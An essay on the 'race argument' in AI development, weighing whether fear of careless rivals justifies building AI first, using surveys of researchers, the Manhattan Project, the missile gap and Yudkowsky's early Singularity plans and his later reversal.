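# The fear that someone else will build unsafe AI, and the pressure on researchers to get there first

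## What the belief is and how it becomes pressure to be first

Some people who work on artificial intelligence believe that a rival company or government will build a system its makers cannot control, and that nobody can prevent it. They may then conclude that the only useful thing left for more careful developers to do is to finish a safe system first. This reasoning is the race argument. A researcher who accepts it sees a slow week at work as losing ground to somebody less careful.

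Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. A powerful system whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare is misaligned (writers in the early 2000s said "Unfriendly AI"). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. A person's timelines are their estimate of how many years remain before AGI. Timelines strongly affect the pressure people feel. Someone who expects AGI in three years rather than thirty has less reason to hope that the field will solve alignment in time, and has to ask what they are doing about it this year.

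Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models). Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes. Anthropic's staff had, but they thought that "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", a belief Coxon rejected. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public the next day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger confirmed the fear was sincere, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that at least some senior people are afraid. The evidence that this fear is why they race is mostly Coxon's word about colleagues'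 motives.

### The five premises

Someone who fears that a rival will build unsafe AI needs five premises to conclude that they should build AI themselves, and the argument fails if any of those premises is false.

1. Someone will build dangerous AI.
2. Nobody can stop them.
3. Whoever is first largely settles the outcome for everyone.
4. We would be more careful than they would.
5. Our joining helps more than it speeds up everyone's work or makes it cheaper and sloppier.

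The claims that someone will build it and that the first to do so settles the outcome are mainly about technology. The claim that nobody can stop it is about politics. The claims about how careful we are and whether we do more good than harm are about ourselves, which makes them the hardest to judge honestly.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the recipe for powerful AI "incredibly simple" and wrote that if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It is unclear how many of the 72 could ever have trained a frontier model. The paper also says that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than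 building it safely. If so, careless developers have an advantage, which makes the fear more reasonable. It also makes joining the race a less reasonable remedy, because a careful developer would have to make up the difference with more money or talent, or by becoming less careful.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that waiting is worth effectively nothing in a race to AGI. On its account, the first to reach AGI would gain decisive military, geopolitical and economic dominance, so the runner-up would lose everything if the leader succeeded. If the leader's system went wrong, the catastrophe would be global and the runner-up would suffer it too. In an ordinary patent race, by contrast, the runner-up still has a business and can learn from the leader's mistakes. The argument depends on the assumption that the winner takes all, and a lead of a few months might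 be worth much less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that racers may well overestimate the prize.

**Politics.** In the January essay, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that even if companies in democratic countries all agreed to stop, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a way to enforce an agreement on them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about AI's future is inevitable. Regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, and Karpf attributes the present race to a handful of companies chasing market share without it.

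On the racing view, two powers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, though both would have been better off if neither had. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who describe the view this way, reject it in part because racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The dilemma treats the other side's choice as fixed while you make yours. If your racing causes the other side to race, you are choosing between a certain race and some chance of no race, and the proof that racing is always better no longer holds. People who act on the belief that nobody can stop the race would then be helping to make it true.

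Amodei's own position has changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, with government help to coordinate. In November he still held that stopping or pausing was infeasible. So even a leading proponent of the view that "nobody can stop it" accepts that development can be slowed, and much of the argument depends on how much.

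A lab can easily claim to be more careful than others. One commenter on *When AI builds itself*, a forum discussion of Anthropic's views on self-improving AI, observed that a lab can think the danger is well above zero and still justify carrying on if it believes that it has better alignment techniques than its competitors and cares more. Several labs can believe this at once, but at most one of them can be right. A simpler explanation in the same discussion is that Anthropic is racing because it has come closer to money and power. Outsiders can't settle whether that is the reason, and people inside the company may not find it much easier.

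Amodei (2026) argues for the fifth premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The theory behind Anthropic was that its existence could lower the overall risk. The company would publish safety methods for others to adopt, and it would attract recruits by behaving well, so that competitors had to match it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He concedes that the strategy works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead accelerates the whole field. Amodei thinks the record vindicates the strategy, but he is hardly a neutral judge of it. Formal models of races are attempts to estimate numerically whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

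His denial deserves to be taken seriously because it contradicts Coxon's description, but it concerns only how Anthropic means to influence other companies. In the same essay, he still holds that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

### Dread and obligation

The argument involves two feelings that are easy to confuse, dread of what other people will do and a sense of what one owes. Simple arithmetic shows why the sense of obligation can grow with the dread.

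Suppose that a careless lab's system would end in catastrophe with probability *p*, and a careful lab's with the lower probability *q*. Suppose also that one researcher's work raises the careful lab's chance of finishing first by *d*. Then the work lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by

*d* × (*p* − *q*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 50%, *q* is 20% and *d* is a tenth of a percentage point. The reduction is then 3 in 10,000, which comes to 2.4 million lives when the researcher multiplies it by eight billion people. If she hears alarming things about the rival and raises *p* to 80%, the gap between *p* and *q* doubles, and the figure rises to 4.8 million. Her abilities and her lab are the same as before, but her lower opinion of the rival has made it twice as hard to justify taking an evening off.

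That line assumes all five premises: that somebody will certainly build the system, that nobody will intervene, that the first system decides the outcome, that *q* is smaller than *p*, and that her work changes only who wins. The kind of fear also matters. Fear that other people are reckless widens the gap between *p* and *q* and strengthens the duty to be first. But fear that nobody can solve alignment raises *q* along with *p* and closes the gap, so a person convinced that every lab would fail equally badly has no reason to race, however frightened they are.

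In practice, the sense of obligation can also outlast the dread. The forum post *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was pretty sure that alignment would be solved by default. Whenever he told people so, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure. This is a single secondhand account, but it shows how a 1% doubt is enough to keep someone working when the whole human population is at stake.

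Coxon, by contrast, feels plenty of dread but has given up the premise that AI development can't be stopped. He is optimistic that the labs can coordinate, and he asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. If development can be stopped, the fear creates a duty to get people to slow down rather than to build faster.

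The pressure also depends on the person's job. Staff who train frontier models speed up the race directly, so they need all five premises. Alignment researchers at universities and nonprofits who build no frontier systems have no competitor to overtake. For them, being first means having a working method before anyone finishes AGI, so they face a deadline and have less reason to worry about speeding up the race. But they depend on someone at a lab choosing to use what they find. Many people, including Hubinger, do alignment research inside a company that builds frontier models. Many builders don't feel the pressure. In *The Singularity Paradox*, the commentator Alberto divides lab staff, without giving numbers, into those who would rather do anything else but believe AI will kill us without them, and those who prefer this work to any other.

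### How common the fear is

The largest social survey of AI researchers suggests that few of them considered extinction their main concern in mid-2024. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London (UCL) study, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 randomly selected researchers whose AI papers had been posted online between 2020 and early 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of those invited.

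One question was open-ended: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand, assigning each to up to three categories. Existential risk, meaning catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, came up in 3.4% of answers (about 126), and alignment and control came up in 4.0%. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgment, and adds that the existential-risk share was about the same in industry as in universities.

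*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a much smaller survey, seems to point the other way. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. Of these, 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (77% in the results table). Field warns that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a safety fellowship.

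The two results are compatible. When people can name only one worry in response to an open question, the possible answers compete. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% and sees disinformation every morning may well write "disinformation", and that answer won't record their estimate of extinction risk. With a closed question, people only have to agree or disagree with a stated idea, which takes no effort and involves no ranking. Field's wording is also about what researchers *should* be concerned about, and a person can agree that a risk deserves concern without being afraid of it. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements.

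Researchers in this field have long argued about how the wording of survey questions affects the answers. When the research group AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, half gave 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought the framing promoted the idea of an existential threat. We can say only that many researchers take the danger seriously when asked about it directly, and that few name it first.

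In the UCL team's survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that those who agreed were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). These are averages over a large group, and the people who want speed may not be the ones who are worried, so the two findings don't establish that respondents were making the race argument. The team also left AGI undefined, and a person can think AGI is inevitable without thinking it is dangerous.

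Both surveys are old for this subject. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the UCL survey came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Both surveys also included few researchers in industry, who matter most here. About 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and Field's industry group numbered 18. Neither survey included a question about whether respondents feared a rival or felt they had to get there first. The closest category in the UCL answers, AI driving international competition and conflict, accounts for 0.2% of them, or about seven people.

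## The atomic scientists who thought they were racing Germany, 1939 to 1961

Physicists urged the United States to build the atomic bomb because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Allied officers searched German laboratories in 1944 and 1945 and found out how far the Germans had got, but nobody can yet check whether AI researchers are right about their rivals.

### What the physicists knew in 1939

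In January 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in the United States, learned that the German chemist Otto Hahn had split the uranium atom. Szilard had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and he saw immediately that if each split atom released spare neutrons, those could split more atoms and might make a bomb possible. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled wanting to find out quickly whether splitting uranium released neutrons, and to get American, British and French laboratories to keep the answer from the Germans.

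Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, said "Nuts!" to the idea of secrecy. He called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% wasn't remote if they might die of it. Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing the possibility down and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

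Szilard first tried to prevent a race, but he failed within weeks. He and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons on 3 March, and the Columbia physicists agreed to hold back their papers. Then Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published the same discovery. Szilard still wanted to hold back the Columbia papers, but Fermi refused, and the department head decided to publish, partly because he wrongly believed that the news had already leaked.

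In July Szilard began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, and he took the problem to Albert Einstein. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August, but they had little evidence of what Germany was doing. Einstein (1939) mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where scientists were repeating American uranium experiments.

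Those clues were thin, but it was reasonable to fear a German bomb in 1939. According to The New York Review of Books, German scientists had told their army about a possible uranium explosive by the end of April, and the army had a research program by August. Walker (1990) argues in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that it was a weapons program and that its scientists knew what they were doing.

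Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who moved to England that year, had worked out the possibility of a bomb in February and tried to put it out of his mind. He worried that German scientists might not have the same scruples, he said in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*. He started work after Germany overran Poland. He planned to deter Hitler by threatening retaliation, and insisted in his memoir that he "never envisaged that we should use it, not even against the Germans" (quoted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*). Some physicists refused to work on the bomb, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*.

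### Germany stopped as the Americans sped up

American fears peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory working on chain reactions, wrote in June that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. He assumed that the Germans knew what his own side knew, and allowed for their earlier start. The conclusion also suited him, because he wanted the American program to go faster.

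That same month the Germans abandoned a full-scale effort. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the decision to a meeting at which Werner Heisenberg, who led the research, told a military delegation he was sceptical. Gottstein adds that a small reactor project continued. The main reasons were practical. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, reports that the physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and that Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

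After the war the British held ten German scientists in a country house and secretly recorded them. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, Walker quotes Heisenberg as saying that the scientists would not have had the "moral courage" in spring 1942 to recommend employing 120,000 men on the project. Some of the group began to say that they had never wanted Hitler to have a bomb, but another called that claim absurd.

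The German scientists also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Neither side knew that only the Allies were still racing after mid-1942.

The Allies learned slowly that Germany was making no real progress toward a bomb. British intelligence had concluded this by the end of 1943, because agents could easily account for Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. In January 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb program, the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. But he would not accept this as final until someone explained repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told congressmen in February that the country was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race to some of them in the past tense.

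In late November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The Germans had stopped trying 29 months earlier. Groves does not seem to have been fully convinced until the following spring.

Groves had set a standard that intelligence could hardly ever meet, because spies who find no bomb project can't prove that none exists. A German bomb would have been so terrible that any remaining doubt was a reason to carry on, and Wellerstein writes that the possibility of one "could be used to justify nearly anything". The AI safety researcher whose friends kept asking whether he was more than 99% sure faced the same argument.

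### Who left, and why the others stayed

Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, early in 1944. He saw almost at once how enormous the American effort was and realised that Germany, which was losing the war, could hardly match it. He stayed anyway, in case the Germans found a shortcut. In March, he recalled, Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. When Rotblat learned late in the year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

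That is Rotblat's own account, published four decades later, and it is probably too simple. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of his biographer, Andrew Brown, that the project partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and the head of the British team had diplomatic reasons to send home anyone who wasn't British. Rotblat himself warned that he had left out personal matters, and that this did not make them unimportant. His departure is therefore weaker evidence that conscience alone can make someone leave than people usually assume.

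In the memoir extract published as *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat asks why scientists who had joined because of Germany did not quit when that reason disappeared. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. These scientists wanted to see whether the calculations would come true, and would debate the use of the bomb after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off their objections until peace came. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat counted all of these people as a minority with a social conscience, and he thought most scientists were content to let someone else decide.

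This account is one man's memory of private conversations, some held long afterwards. After he announced he was leaving, the head of security forbade him to discuss his reasons, and his cover story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The order also kept colleagues who shared his doubts from learning that he had left because of them.

The answers help explain how a project can outlive the reason people joined it. Someone who came to deter Hitler could, just by staying, end up building a weapon for use against Japan, a country with no bomb of its own, without ever deciding to. There was always a sensible-sounding later date for thinking about it. The new reasons weren't necessarily bad, since ending a war sooner is a serious purpose. But few people seem to have asked whether they would have joined for those reasons in 1942.

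Szilard did not resign either, but he tried to influence policy on the bomb. According to CERN Courier, he prepared a memo for Roosevelt in March 1945 on the bomb's long-term consequences, and Einstein again wrote to the president to help him get a hearing. In July, Szilard and 69 co-signers declared in *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) that with Germany's defeat "this danger is averted". They asked the president not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Belfield says that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching President Truman.

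Edward Teller, who had driven Szilard to see Einstein in 1939, was unconvinced. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, he argued that working out "this dreadful thing" by accident gave scientists no special say in its use, and that using it in combat might even help convince people that the next war would be fatal; deterring Germany was no longer part of the argument.

Einstein later said that he would not have taken part had he known that the fear was unjustified (quoted in Vice's *Einstein's Letter to President Roosevelt*). Walker thinks that without the German threat there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945, and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards. Nobody can test that, but it is plausible because the United States would have had trouble justifying the cost in peacetime. Germany had dropped out of the race, but the American project helped to create a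 new rival in the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949 with a great deal of help from spies in the Manhattan Project.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. American officials soon feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have enough missiles to destroy the American bomber force on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked closely with the Air Force. In his memoir, which Belfield quotes at length, he describes working seventy-hour weeks in his first summer there. He and another young colleague did not join the generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect.

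In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and would have thousands later in the decade. Ellsberg told The Real News about the estimates circulating in 1961 and about a new figure, based on satellite photographs, that a colleague showed him that September without authorisation. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) is the declassified official estimate from that month.

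| Who made the estimate in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Strategic Air Command, August | 1,000 | The Real News |
| State Department | about 160 | The Real News |
| CIA | about 120 | The Real News |
| Air Force intelligence, dissenting in September | about 50 launchers | State Department |
| Joint official estimate, September | 10–25 launchers | State Department |
| New figure as Ellsberg remembered it | 4 | The Real News |

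Ellsberg's figure of four is lower than the official estimate, which allowed for sites that the satellites had missed. But a later estimate, also published by the State Department, found that the Soviets had put their first-generation missile on only four launchers at one complex, so he seems to have been about right. On either figure the Soviets were behind the United States, which had about forty ICBMs by Ellsberg's count, rather than ahead as people had feared.

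The Army and Navy had said all along that the Soviets had "a few" ICBMs. Ellsberg's Air Force colleagues thought they were lowballing the number to hold down the Air Force budget, and he heard the word "treasonous". Air Force intelligence was still resisting the low estimate in September, and one of its four main reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". How dangerous a rival would be is a separate question from how close it has got, but someone who is very frightened of the danger can easily overestimate the rival's progress.

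The build-up continued after the figures were corrected, just as the Manhattan Project had continued after a similar correction. According to Ellsberg, officials reviewed whether American forces were adequate in light of the new figures and concluded that they were, but nobody asked whether there might be too many. The defense secretary, Robert McNamara, could not justify more than about 400 missiles but aimed for 1,000, because he thought Congress would impeach him if he went lower. Secrecy also helped keep the build-up going, since Ellsberg couldn't tell his colleagues at RAND what he had seen.

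The Soviets did eventually build missiles, and the later American estimate put them at 205–235 launchers by mid-1964. Belfield thinks the American sprint brought the arms race forward by about five years. That may be so, but the Soviets had been developing a second-generation missile since about 1958, so some build-up was coming anyway.

### How far this applies to AI

Belfield wrote the essay as a warning to AI researchers. He feared that they would come to believe in an "AGI gap", probably with China, and rush into a national race, only to find that no one was racing against them. Some people in the field already saw the Manhattan Project as a model, and Sam Altman had proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015.

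Readers raised two good objections. The first was that Belfield was judging in hindsight, and that starting the project was the right bet when the Nazis might have gained a monopoly on the bomb. He largely agrees about the early years. The second was that he had picked two cases that suit his argument. In a case that doesn't, American officials expected the Soviets to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, and they took four years. Belfield replied that he meant to offer a cautionary tale rather than a general pattern. The history doesn't support anything stronger, because people have badly overestimated some hidden rivals and badly underestimated others.

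AI companies can also see much more of their rivals than Compton could see of the German program. A company can buy access to a competitor's released model and test it the same day. It can't see the models that the competitor keeps to itself, so it may misjudge the distance between them by some months, but the competitor is real. In that respect, today's race is different from the missile gap.

A rival's progress still needs to be checked repeatedly. Belfield suggests watching where computing power goes, what governments spend, and whether leading researchers suddenly stop publishing. It would also help to decide beforehand what evidence would be enough to change course. Groves never did, so he could always ask for more evidence.

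Whether being first would help is a harder question, and the atomic case is a poor guide to it. Rotblat wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use his. For that, they didn't need to be first, as long as they had one in time to retaliate. Unlike a bomb, a misaligned AI might act without anyone deciding to use it, and the threat of retaliation would not deter it. Building a misaligned AI first would protect nobody, so an AI company has to keep checking its own work as well as its rival's.

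Joseph Rotblat could leave the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up its bomb program. AI researchers are unlikely to get similar news, because their competitors really exist, and if one drops out there will be others. A researcher who plans to stop once there is no rival may therefore never reach that point.

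## The first plans to build friendly AI before a catastrophe, 1999 to 2012

The race argument entered AI through fear of nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom). In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen, expected nanotechnology to wipe out the human race, and he wanted a superintelligence to arrive first and prevent that. He argued for this on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to outgrow human limits. The archived posts are good evidence of what he and his critics thought, but we can't infer much from a list of enthusiasts about AI researchers in general.

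### Racing against nanotechnology

In *Re: Major Technologies*, posted in January, Yudkowsky (1999) predicted that the first uses of nanotechnology would be entirely destructive. He expected that naive researchers would release what they knew and someone would reduce the Earth to "grey goo", a mass of self-copying machines. Billy Brown, another list member, objected that these researchers had thought a good deal about how to avoid that.

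By 25 March Yudkowsky had put numbers on it, which survive in a reply by den Otter (1999), *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. Humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". A war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015, and might come as early as 2003. The most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off was 2020, although his own project, Elisson, might just manage it by 2006. On the realistic dates, then, AI would arrive at least five years too late. He asked whether readers could see why he wasn't being picky about what kind of Singularity he would accept. (The Singularity was the list's word for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and its members called superintelligences "Powers".)

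In the same thread, Brown (1999) quotes him as saying that how the Powers would treat humanity was "a fifty-fifty coinflip", but that this still offered ten times the chance of all the other happy outcomes combined.

The argument compares the probability *h* that a superintelligence would turn out benevolent with the probability *s* that humanity would survive without one. Making AI more likely to arrive first improves the odds of survival whenever *h* is larger than *s*. If *s* is only 5%, even a 10% chance of benevolence is high enough. On this reasoning, Yudkowsky (1999), answering den Otter a few hours later, recommended creating an AI Power "as fast as possible" and "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence".

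In *Re: >H: The next 100 months*, from October, Yudkowsky (1999) changed his estimate of *h* from 50% to a range of 10% to 60% but kept his conclusion. He was answering Xiaoguang Li, a list member who thought it more than 99% likely that a Power would find humans about as significant as humans find virus particles. If Li was right, *h* was under 1% and the case for hurrying failed. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know.

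That post also shows why speed seemed to have no downside. He wrote that if benevolent Powers were possible at all, it would be because nothing stood in the way of creating them, and "not because we mounted a heroic effort". In his view, the builders' care hardly affected *h*, so going slowly would gain little. Unlike later versions of the race argument, this one didn't depend on one lab being more careful than another.

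### The replies on the list

Den Otter thought Yudkowsky had ranked the two dangers in the wrong order. He saw nanotechnology as fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, whereas a Power would be beyond anyone's control. He considered any Power other than oneself an unacceptable threat. He therefore argued that a rational person would do almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become a Power himself, and suggested moving to Mars in the meantime.

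Yudkowsky replied that everyone else could reason the same way, so they would all sabotage one another and the result would be "a snake-pit" with at most one winner. Den Otter accepted this and proposed that a group pool its money and brains and transcend at the same time. Michael Lorrey wanted to vet the candidates with lie detectors and something like an oath of office, but den Otter pointed out that the rich could bribe the investigators, and that a kind person might not stay kind after becoming a Power. They were arguing about who could be trusted to be first and whether rivals could agree to finish together, which are still the main questions about a race.

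Brown thought humanity would probably survive in any case. But he also wanted to go faster because people would die of old age while they waited for practical immortality, which would be a reason to hurry even without a rival.

Other list members doubted the whole scenario. Brown quotes Anders Sandberg's complaint that nobody was checking these ideas against reality. Sandberg wrote that technology does not necessarily advance in jumps, and that if one group has something, many others probably have it or are close. That would make both a sudden nanotechnological takeover and a single all-powerful AI less likely. Lyle Burkhead (1999) told the list that its members were as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Yudkowsky answered that there was obviously a 1% chance of the Earth being destroyed, and asked why it could not be 10%, 70% or 95%. He added that no "protective field" saves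 people from their own mistakes. This is true, but it only shows that the probability could be high, and his plan depended on it actually being high.

In August Yudkowsky replied to critics who wanted a different technology to come first. One of them, den Otter, kept describing personal plans, so in *Re: IA vs. AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked for a forecast of what would happen without any intervention. His own "Yudkowskyless projection" had nanotechnological war first, then AI, then uploading (copying a human mind into a computer). He backed AI because it was the first desirable outcome in that sequence, and said he would have backed uploading if it had come before AI.

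It's a good rule, because it makes people separate what they expect from what they want. But projections also need accurate dates, and den Otter checked one of them. Yudkowsky had said that his estimate of uploading in 2040 came from an article by Ralph Merkle. Den Otter read the article, could not find the estimate, and noticed that Merkle had left nanotechnology out. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, Yudkowsky (1999) conceded both points and gave new estimates. He now expected uploading four years after nanotechnology, defences against accidental goo after one year, and military goo after three months. The order was unchanged, but he gave no source for the new numbers.

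He also explained why he would do nothing to oppose the people developing nanotechnology. He said he couldn't stop it, and could only discourage the developers he had some influence over, who were "probably the best of all evils". This is an argument from replaceability, the claim that if one person refuses a job, somebody else will do it anyway. He then wondered whether any technology that could save the world, including AI, might also be able to destroy it two years earlier. He set the worry aside because he guessed that AI would jump from below human intelligence to far above it too quickly for anyone to misuse it.

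Asked in April whether the Singularity was inevitable, Yudkowsky (1999) called it "absolutely contingent" in *Re: LIST: Singularitarians*, since destroying the planet would prevent it. But he saw no lasting alternative to either the Singularity or destruction, so he thought waiting meant choosing destruction. Den Otter (2000) did see an alternative, and suggested in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky* that private individuals contact the leading AI scientists and their funders, explain the danger and try to reach a compromise. Den Otter hinted at coercion if that failed.

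### The plan and its dates

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced a full strategy. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wrote, "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology" (Yudkowsky, 2000). He estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate: nanotechnology in 2010, AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040. He therefore set a target of 2010 for AI, ten years earlier than his estimate, and preferred 2005.

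The plan was to publish the core of an AI as free software and improve it until it was useful to programmers. Businesses would adopt it to cut the cost of writing software, and an industry would grow around it and do much of the development. A nonprofit institute would pay for the first prototype and the last stage. Yudkowsky guessed that the project would need about $100,000 to start, and $300,000 available to be sure of lasting three years.

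Two of his rules for choosing between futures are close to premises of the later race argument. One was to assume that in any large group at least one person will do the thing you are afraid of. The other was to judge an action by how far it shifts the probabilities, and by how much better one outcome is than the other. By the same reasoning, a researcher's evening off looks like a large loss. He also wanted supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the regulations if they passed. This follows if AI is what will prevent the catastrophe, because a government that slows AI down then makes the catastrophe more likely.

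Yudkowsky opposed overwork, at least in writing, even with a deadline of five or ten years for humanity's survival. He warned that projects which rely on willpower to make up for missing resources tend to burn people out, "especially programmers". He rejected the idea that people must work 16-hour days to be worthy of saving the world, and was more impressed by those who planned well enough not to need such hours.

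The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began in July 2000. That October, the institute estimated on its website that transhuman AI would arrive between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010", and called this a guess that depended heavily on funding. It also said that such an AI would be friendly if built to the institute's own design. Eighteen months earlier, Yudkowsky had called whether it would be friendly a coin flip. He may have learned something about AI design in between, but an organisation looking for donors also has a reason to sound confident. A list post from early 2001, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, described 2025 as "ridiculously far" beyond the expected date.

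The dates the institute considered most likely passed without a transhuman AI, and so did 2020. Nobody had fought a nanotechnological war by 2015 or built the machines for one. The absence of those machines is stronger evidence against the forecast of extinction than human survival is, because nobody would be alive to see such a forecast come true. AI did advance, but by a route that Yudkowsky had dismissed. He wrote in the plan that building a mind was not a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", which is a fair description of the recipe that Amodei now calls incredibly simple. Yudkowsky was right that AI would become a tool for writing software, though it took much longer than he had hoped.

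The mistake about nanotechnology matters more than the mistake about AI. If the plan had worked on schedule and his odds were right, the people behind it would have accepted a roughly even chance of hostile superintelligence to escape a nanotechnology war that wasn't coming.

### The change of mind

At first the institute kept its deadline but added a safety problem, since the builders now had to get the AI's benevolence right. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, by Yudkowsky, describes the design features that would make an AI benevolent. In late 2002 he realised how much difference this requirement made, as he recounts in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008).

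Looking back at his AI proposals of 1997, he saw that they would have been deadly, so far as they were coherent enough to do anything. He had no code and was nowhere near running any, but he refused to take comfort from that, because he had "proposed and intended to build the gun", load it and fire it at his own head. He decided to stop and say that he did not yet know how to do this. That was hard to say in a field where people expected working code or a start-up about to write some.

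He also turned against the race argument itself. He now thought that even the best available project could kill everyone, so "we would be more careful than they would" might be true and still not be enough. In the terms of the 1999 comparison, he now thought *h* was close to zero for a hurried project, because only a tiny fraction of possible designs would work.

Yudkowsky thought other builders didn't see this because some dangers were easier for them to imagine than others. They could vividly imagine reading in the newspaper that somebody had beaten them, and those with companies could imagine running out of money. The possibility that their own mistake would kill six billion people did not feel as real. When someone raised safety, they answered that a careless project would get there first, and he admitted that he used to say the same. He also conceded that it is unsafe to say what other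 people are thinking, and his evidence is mainly himself. But his explanation fits the wartime physicists fairly well, since they worried a great deal about a German bomb and less about what would happen to their own.

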